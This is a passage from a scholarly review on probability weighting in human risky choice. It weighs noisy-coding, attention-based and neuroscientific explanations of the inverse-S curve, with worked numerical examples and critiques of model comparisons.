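Repulsion is the least intuitive of these. Suppose precision is high near 0 and declines towards the middle, and a signal reads 0.10. The true probability may be a little lower or higher, but because precision is worse above 0.10, a wider range of probabilities above it than below it could have produced the signal. The average of the candidates is therefore above 0.10.

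If probabilities are encoded as log odds with noise of variance σ², repulsion equals 2σ²p(1 - p)(1 - 2p). With σ² = 0.2, it adds 0.017 to a probability of 0.05 and 0.038 to one of 0.20, leaves 0.50 unchanged, and subtracts 0.038 from 0.80. The curve is therefore an inverse-S even with a flat prior, when a person does not expect middling probabilities more than others.

Tong and colleagues argue that the inverse-S implies precision that peaks near 0 and 1. In the usual formulas, the curve meets the diagonal at both ends. Regression from the boundaries would be strongest there, so it cannot be the main cause unless precision at the ends is infinite. The remaining explanation is repulsion, which raises small probabilities and lowers large ones only if precision falls from 0 to the middle and rises again towards 1.

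This argument assumes that the distortion vanishes at the ends, whereas the bounded log-odds model has jumps there. It also leaves out the prior, which could bend the curve too if it had the right shape. The model comparisons partly address this omission, because the model with uniform precision fitted worse even with a completely free prior.

Those comparisons used three datasets: dot judgments from 86 people, including Zhang and colleagues' 75 participants; valuations of gambles by those same 75; and 187,150 choices between gambles by another 153 people. In all three, the best model left both the precision and the prior free, and its estimated precision was highest near 0 and 1. For the dot judgments, a model with bounded log-odds encoding and a free prior fitted about as well. Tying precision to the prior, as efficient coding requires, made the fit to those judgments substantially worse.

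The dot judgments also varied less near one half than on either side. In the free model, this dip comes from a sharp peak in the prior near one half, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model predicts the most variation there. A habit of clicking the centre of the response scale could also produce the dip.

### Does the most flexible model win too easily?

The winning model has 403 parameters per person in the dot task, compared with 203 for the model with uniform precision. Tong and colleagues reply that their main score, the corrected Akaike information criterion, includes a penalty for every parameter. Lower scores are better, and the penalty for k parameters and n trials is 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n - k - 1).

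That formula breaks down when there are more parameters than trials, because the second term becomes negative. In the gamble valuations, the free model has 406 parameters, but nobody completed more than 330 trials. For someone with 330 trials, the free model's penalty is about -3,480, which greatly improves its score, while the penalty for the model with uniform precision is about 1,100. The same problem affects the 24 people who judged only 330 displays of dots. These scores therefore do not resolve the objection.

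Tong and colleagues' other test is a better check for overfitting. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of a person's trials and used it to predict the rest, so parameters that only fitted chance variation would make the predictions worse. The free model again did best in every dataset. Although it could have fitted almost any pattern of precision, the estimated precision peaked near 0 and 1 each time. The agreement between the dot and valuation tasks is weaker evidence than it looks because mostly the same people did both, but the choice data came from a separate group.

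### Two common proportions

Efficient coding and a flexible prior make opposite predictions about how people adapt. In Tong and colleagues' formula, if precision matches the prior, repulsion is exactly twice as strong as attraction except near the boundaries, so estimates should move away from the values a person sees most often. If the prior adapts but precision does not, estimates should move towards those values.

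Tong and colleagues had 26 people judge at least 740 displays each, with proportions clustered around two values, one below 0.5 and one above. Estimates moved towards both values. The recovered prior had two peaks, while precision stayed highest near 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues' model could not reproduce the pattern because it has only one anchor. The free model predicted new answers better than efficient coding in 98.1% of repeated resamples of the participants.

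These results are easier to reconcile with Bedi and colleagues' experiments than the two papers suggest. In Tong and colleagues' formula, regression from a boundary should be small at 0 and 1, where precision is high, but large at a boundary placed at 0.5, where precision is low. An invented boundary could therefore produce a marked double curve even if the natural boundaries contribute little to the ordinary inverse-S. Tong and colleagues also represented the boundary account by a model with uniform precision, whereas Bedi and colleagues' model includes efficient encoding.

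The conflict with Frydman and Jin is harder to resolve. Attraction to a common value flattens the curve around it, but their participants' valuations became more sensitive over the probabilities they had seen most often. Tong and colleagues suggest that the prior adapts quickly and precision slowly, but this cannot fully explain the conflict, because Frydman and Jin's effect also appeared within a short experiment. The tasks may account for the difference, since practice with written percentages and prices could make valuations more sensitive in a way that glimpses of dots do not. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same clustered probabilities both as percentages and as dots.

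## Evidence from attention and brain activity

A valuation or judgment is the end of a process that takes several seconds, so researchers also record what people look at before they choose and how their brains respond to the odds. These records can be used to test theories that attribute the inverse-S to attention alone, without any misperception of probability.

### Payoffs that stand out

In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's salience theory, an outcome stands out when the available options pay very different amounts in it. Suppose someone chooses between a ticket with a 5% chance of $25 and a sure $1.25. If the ticket wins, it pays $25 against the sure $1.25, and if it loses, it pays $0 against $1.25. One measure of salience divides the difference between the two payoffs by their sum plus a constant. With a constant of $1, salience is 0.87 for winning and 0.56 for losing, so winning stands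 out. The person then multiplies the probability of the less salient outcome by a factor below 1 and rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1. With a factor of 0.7, the 5% chance gets a weight of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95), or 0.07. When the choice is between a 95% chance of $25 and a sure $23.75, losing stands out, and winning gets a weight of 0.93.

This rule shifts the log odds of every probability by 0.36, upwards if winning stands out and downwards if losing does. It overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, but its graph in log odds is two lines with a slope of 1 and a sudden drop between them. A smoother discounting rule would round off the drop. With the same constant, the drop comes at a probability of about 12% for a $25 prize and about 7% for a $100 prize, so the rule overweights fewer probabilities when the prize is larger. The bids in Khaw and colleagues'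 study changed with the prize in the same direction.

Salience theory applies only where payoffs differ between outcomes, so it cannot explain why people overvalue Oprea's mirrors, which pay the same amount whatever happens, or why they misjudge the share of black dots in a display. It also calculates attention from the payoffs, whereas other models start from where people actually look.

### Looking longer at one option

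Krajbich and colleagues proposed the attentional drift diffusion model for simple choices, such as those between snacks. A person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a boundary, which triggers a choice. The evidence grows faster for the option they are looking at. As *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* sets out the model, each step adds random noise and one of two amounts:

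- d(L - θR) while the person looks at the left option
- d(θL - R) while they look at the right option

L and R are the values of the options, d sets the overall speed, and θ lies between 0 and 1. When θ = 1, where the person looks has no effect. The smaller θ is, the less an option's value counts while the person is looking at the other option.

Suppose θ is 0.6 and someone choosing between a sure sum and a gamble spends 60% of the time looking at the sure sum. On average, the evidence then moves in proportion to 0.84 times the sure sum minus 0.76 times the gamble's expected payoff. The two options balance when the sure sum is about 90% of the expected payoff. A 50% chance of $25 would therefore seem worth $11.31 instead of $12.50. This implies a decision weight of 0.45, even though the person used the true probability of 0.5.

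The same 10% reduction applies to every gamble, but a certain prize keeps a weight of 1 by definition. A smooth curve fitted to these choices must run below the diagonal and then climb steeply just before certainty. Zilker and Pachur (2021) demonstrated this kind of effect in *Nonlinear Probability Weighting Can Reflect Attentional Biases in Sequential Sampling*. They simulated choices with the attention model, varying the direction and strength of the bias in looking, and fitted prospect theory to the results. A bias towards the sure option gave a lower and more strongly curved weighting function than a bias towards the gamble.

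The simulations show that a weighting function can be curved even when probabilities are not distorted. But a constant bias towards the sure option lowers all the weights, so it cannot make people overweight small probabilities. For that to happen, people would have to look more at a gamble when its chance of winning is small. Zilker and Pachur also reanalysed earlier experiments and found a pattern of this kind. In choices between two gambles, the inverse-S was stronger when people paid less attention to the gamble that was more likely to deliver its most extreme payoff.

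The model takes looking as given, so it does not explain why anyone's gaze would favour long shots. The review *Toward an attentional turn in research on risky choice* (Zilker and Pachur, 2022) lists possible reasons, including that some options are more complex or have more widely spread payoffs. People may also look at an option because they are already inclined to choose it, since their gaze tends to settle on their eventual choice as they decide. Looking and weighting could then be correlated without attention causing either the choice or the weighting curve.

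The model predicts that attention has the opposite effect for losses, pushing people towards the option they are not looking at. If both options are worth -1 and θ is 0.52, looking at the left one adds an amount proportional to -1 + 0.52, or -0.48, which favours the right one. *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2026) reports two eye-tracking experiments that found no such reversal. Participants favoured the gamble they had looked at longer, by about as much for losses as for gains. The model fits the data better if it assumes that people first rescale each value relative to the worst and best available, so that even losses count as small positive amounts. Zilker and Pachur's argument about gains still holds with this correction, but a weighting function for losses derived from the original model would have the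 attentional bias in the wrong direction.

### What people read before they choose

Attention to probabilities may matter as well as attention to whole options. In *Prospect Theory Reflects Selective Allocation of Attention*, Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018) hid each payoff and probability behind an on-screen box that opened only while the participant's cursor was over it. Ninety people each made 91 choices between pairs of gambles and repeated them about three weeks later. On a typical problem, they spent 7.5 seconds on the payoffs and 6.1 seconds on the probabilities.

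People who spent less time reading the probabilities had flatter slopes in log odds, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.46). The correlation was still 0.24 after Pachur and colleagues controlled for the total time spent on each problem, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because careful participants read longer and choose better. Measurement error can explain only part of the link's weakness, because both the slopes and the reading times were fairly stable between sessions, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.83.

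Pachur and colleagues suggest that a person who reads a probability briefly represents it more coarsely. Short reading times would then be a source of cognitive noise, which the noise accounts predict will flatten the slope. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who cares little about the odds has less reason to study them. In a second experiment, they directed people's attention to gains or to losses, which changed how strongly people avoided losses. This is good evidence that attention can affect choices, but the experiment did not manipulate attention to probabilities.

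The two kinds of attention are largely separate. Zilker and Pachur (2023), in *Attribute attention and option attention in risky choice*, reanalysed the gains-only and losses-only choices from the first experiment. How people divided their time between probabilities and payoffs was at best weakly related to how they divided it between the two gambles, and each had its own effect on the weighting function. Departures from linear weighting appeared mainly when at least one of the two divisions was uneven. Someone who skims the percentages may therefore have much the same curve as someone who reads them carefully but dwells on the long shot, though the two would need different kinds of help to choose better.

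### Why examine unlikely outcomes too often?

*Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why people might give unlikely outcomes disproportionate attention. In its model, a person evaluates a gamble by repeatedly sampling its possible outcomes, whether by thinking about them, recalling them or looking at them on the page. Each sample gives a noisy impression of one payoff, whereas the samples in decision by sampling are remembered probabilities. The person can choose how often to sample each outcome, and these frequencies need not match the outcomes' probabilities.

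If all payoffs were equally hard to perceive, it would be best to sample each outcome in proportion to its probability. Suppose an outcome has probability p, each sample of its payoff has a standard deviation of s, and the person devotes a share q of their samples to it. The outcome then adds an amount proportional to p²s²/q to the squared error in the gamble's estimated value. The total error is smallest when q is proportional to p × s, which makes q equal to p when the noise is equal. If the noise is twice as large for a 10% outcome as for the 90% alternative, the best share for the unlikely outcome rises from 10% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%.

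Netzer and colleagues prove that unlikely outcomes tend to be noisier in decisions where the gamble and the sure alternative are close in value. Precision is useful only in these decisions, because otherwise the choice is obvious. A likely extreme payoff usually makes a gamble clearly good or clearly bad, so in close decisions the extreme payoffs tend to come from unlikely outcomes. People also perceive extreme payoffs least precisely, since an efficient perceptual scale is most precise for common payoffs. Extra samples of unlikely outcomes compensate for this imprecision. The theorem covers a large class of environments, but it assumes that a person collects a great many samples.

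Oversampling distorts choices only when people pool their impressions of the different outcomes. A person who keeps the outcomes separate can estimate each payoff and multiply it by its true probability, so a 5% chance of $25 is worth $1.25 however often they think about winning. If they pool the impressions instead, and 15% of the samples are of winning, they value the gamble at about $3.75, assuming a roughly linear perceptual scale. Netzer and colleagues expect people to take this shortcut in complex or unfamiliar situations. But the inverse-S also appears in gambles with just two plainly stated outcomes, so their account requires people to pool impressions in these simple gambles too.

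The theory agrees with several known patterns, such as stronger risk attitudes under time pressure, but these patterns don't show how often people sample each outcome. Eye movements provide more direct evidence. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* (Fiedler and Glöckner, 2012) found that people looked more often at larger outcomes and at more likely ones. The second finding is compatible with oversampling of unlikely outcomes. If a 5% outcome received 20% of the looks and a 95% outcome received 80%, the likelier outcome would still get more looks, even though the unlikely one's share was four times its probability. A direct test would compare each outcome's share of looks with its probability, then check whether people who oversample more also have more distorted weights. Even then, looking again at a printed number may have little in common with imagining a win, so looks may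 be a poor measure of sampling.

### A curved signal in the striatum

Researchers can use brain recordings to look for the distortion before a person states a price or choice. Much of this work concerns the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards. Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nearby neural activity.

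To test whether the brain codes probability nonlinearly, researchers have to separate that coding from the coding of value, which they can do with gambles that combine different odds and prizes. A 5% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $10 both have an expected payoff of $5. With the weights fitted to Tversky and Kahneman's data and linear utility, the first is worth $13 and the second $4.60. A brain region that tracked expected payoffs would respond equally to both, while one that tracked weighted values would respond much more to the first. Diminishing utility cannot explain a stronger response to the first gamble, because it lowers the value of the larger prize relative to the smaller one.

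In *Neural Response to Reward Anticipation under Risk Is Nonlinear in Probabilities*, Hsu, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) scanned people's brains while they valued monetary gambles. Activity in the striatum was nonlinear in probability, in the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Across people, it also correlated with how nonlinear their decisions were. Hsu and colleagues took this to suggest that the distortion of probability is already present when the brain encodes rewards.

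Other studies suggest that the striatum responds linearly to probability and that the cortex distorts it. Tobler and colleagues (2008) recorded brain activity in 16 people who made no choices. *Neural Representation of Reward Probability* (Kool, Getz and Botvinick, 2013) reports that in this study two areas of the prefrontal cortex transformed probability nonlinearly, each in a different way, while the striatal response was essentially linear. The paper also cites work by Abler and colleagues (2006), in which the striatum's response to a surprising reward varied linearly with the reward's probability, and three studies that found nonlinear signals in the cortex.

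Kool and colleagues tested this division with a different distortion, the illusion of control, in which people think they are more likely to win with a gamble they have chosen themselves. Participants picked one of three identical spinners, and on half the trials the computer replaced their choice with another. Among the 14 people who rated their confidence, keeping their own spinner raised it as much as an extra 4.6 percentage points of winning area would have. In a separate group of 29, the striatum responded less to a win when the winning area was larger, as expected if the win was less surprising. Keeping their own spinner made no detectable difference to this response. But the second group gave no confidence ratings, and the illusion of control may not have the same cause as inverse-S weighting.

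Studies may disagree about the striatum partly for statistical reasons. For the probabilities 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, the correlation between the true probability and the fitted decision weight is 0.996. Unless the gambles are well chosen, an inverse-S is therefore hard to distinguish from a straight line in noisy brain scans, and failing to detect curvature is weak evidence for linear coding. The studies also measured brain activity at different stages. Hsu and colleagues measured it while participants valued a gamble, and Kool and colleagues measured the response to a gamble's result.

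### Single neurons and two kinds of signal

Single-cell recordings avoid fMRI's averaging across many neurons. *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry* reports such recordings from the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys viewing lotteries. A utility function multiplied by a probability weighting function described the activity of individual neurons. However, the weighting function was concave in both the neurons and the monkeys' behaviour, so it overweighted all probabilities, not only small ones. The match between neurons and behaviour supports the idea that the brain computes something like a weighted value, but it does not explain the inverse-S.

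A concave signal can also arise without any distortion of probability. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* reports that dopamine neurons, which send signals to the striatum, respond in two ways to a cue for a possible juice reward. A brief burst reflects the expected reward, and slower activity follows the risk, which is greatest when the probability is 50%. The variance of an all-or-nothing reward is proportional to p(1 - p). If a recording measured p + 0.4p(1 - p), it would give 0.07 for a probability of 0.05, 0.60 for 0.50 and 0.97 for 0.95. A mixture of value and risk could therefore look like concave weighting, but not like an inverse-S, because p(1 - p) raises the signal by the same amount at 5% and at 95%.

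### Following uncertainty from moment to moment

In the bounded log-odds model, the same quantity, p(1 - p), approximates a person's uncertainty about a proportion. Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, looked for signs of this uncertainty in brain activity using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. Their 22 participants watched displays of orange and blue dots that changed every 150 milliseconds. The sequence could stop at any moment, and participants then had to report the last share of one colour, so they had to track it throughout.

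On half the trials, the share, p, alternated between values below and above 50% at 3.33 cycles per second. On the other half, it alternated between values near 50% and values further away, so p(1 - p) had that rhythm but p did not. Brain activity followed both rhythms, although the task never required anyone to track p(1 - p). Information about p was clearest about 327 milliseconds after a display appeared, and information about p(1 - p) about 419 milliseconds after. This order fits a process in which the brain registers a proportion and then discounts it for uncertainty. The p(1 - p) signal is unlikely to reflect risk, since people were judging dots, not gambles.

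Ren and colleagues also linked the neural signals to the distortion. The slope in log odds was about 26% higher for displays of 100 to 900 dots than for displays of 10 to 90. People whose slopes rose more also tended to show a larger rise in the neural response to p relative to the response to p(1 - p) (r = 0.67). This correlation was found at one of 102 sensors, in a small sample and with a one-sided test, though Ren and colleagues corrected for the number of sensors.

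The increase in slope conflicts with Zhang and Maloney's earlier finding that slopes fell as the number of dots grew. Ren and colleagues assume that people take in more dots from larger displays. Their median estimates imply that people take in about 7 dots out of 50 and 15 or 16 out of 500, which would roughly halve the uncertainty. The assumption is plausible, but it lets the model explain both rising and falling slopes.

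### Where does the distortion begin?

In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, a signal in the striatum matched weighted value. This would be expected if the striatum distorted the probability, if it received a probability that other regions had already distorted, or if the person had looked longer at the winning outcome. The signal's correlation with individual choices does not distinguish between these explanations, because a distortion at any earlier stage would affect both the signal and the choice.

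In the 2026 study *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, participants estimated the chance that a hidden process had changed. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, both usually associated with value, followed these estimates, although participants were judging a probability and not pricing a gamble.

*Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex plays causal role in probability weighting during risky choice* reports that reducing activity in this region with magnetic pulses changed people's probability weighting. This is stronger evidence that the region contributes to weighting than a correlation would be. But it does not show at which stage the region acts, because the effect of the pulses outlasts them and can alter how people read the options, value them and choose between them. The paper suggests that the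 pulses may have changed weighting by disrupting a circuit between the cortex and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

Another approach is to measure the noise at an early stage and follow its effects, as *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* (de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) did for payoffs. Thirty people chose between a sure sum and a gamble, shown one after the other as clouds of coins, so they had to remember the first payoff. When the gamble came first, people tended to seek risk at the lowest stakes and avoid it at the highest, as they would if they remembered payoffs as closer to the average than they were. When signals in the parietal cortex, an area that represents number, were noisier, choices were less consistent and further from risk-neutral. The gamble always had a 55% chance of winning, so the experiment does not test probability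 weighting.

A similar experiment could vary the probability and show it before the payoff. If the distortion begins in perception, noisier early signals about the probability should predict a flatter weighting curve, and the same signals should appear when people only judge a proportion. If it begins in valuation, the early signals should be accurate and the same in both tasks, and the curve should emerge only once the payoff appears. Showing each number alone for a fixed time would also test whether the inverse-S persists when people cannot choose where to look.

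Decoding a probability from brain activity does not show whether the brain's code is distorted, because a decoder can recover the true value from a distorted code. Ren and colleagues used proportions from 0.1 to 0.9, and over that range probability and log odds have a correlation above 0.99, so their decoding results could hardly distinguish the two scales. A better measure is how much the brain's responses differ between neighbouring values. On a log-odds scale, the responses to 5% and 10% should differ nearly four times as much as those to 45% and 50%, while on a linear scale the two differences should be equal.
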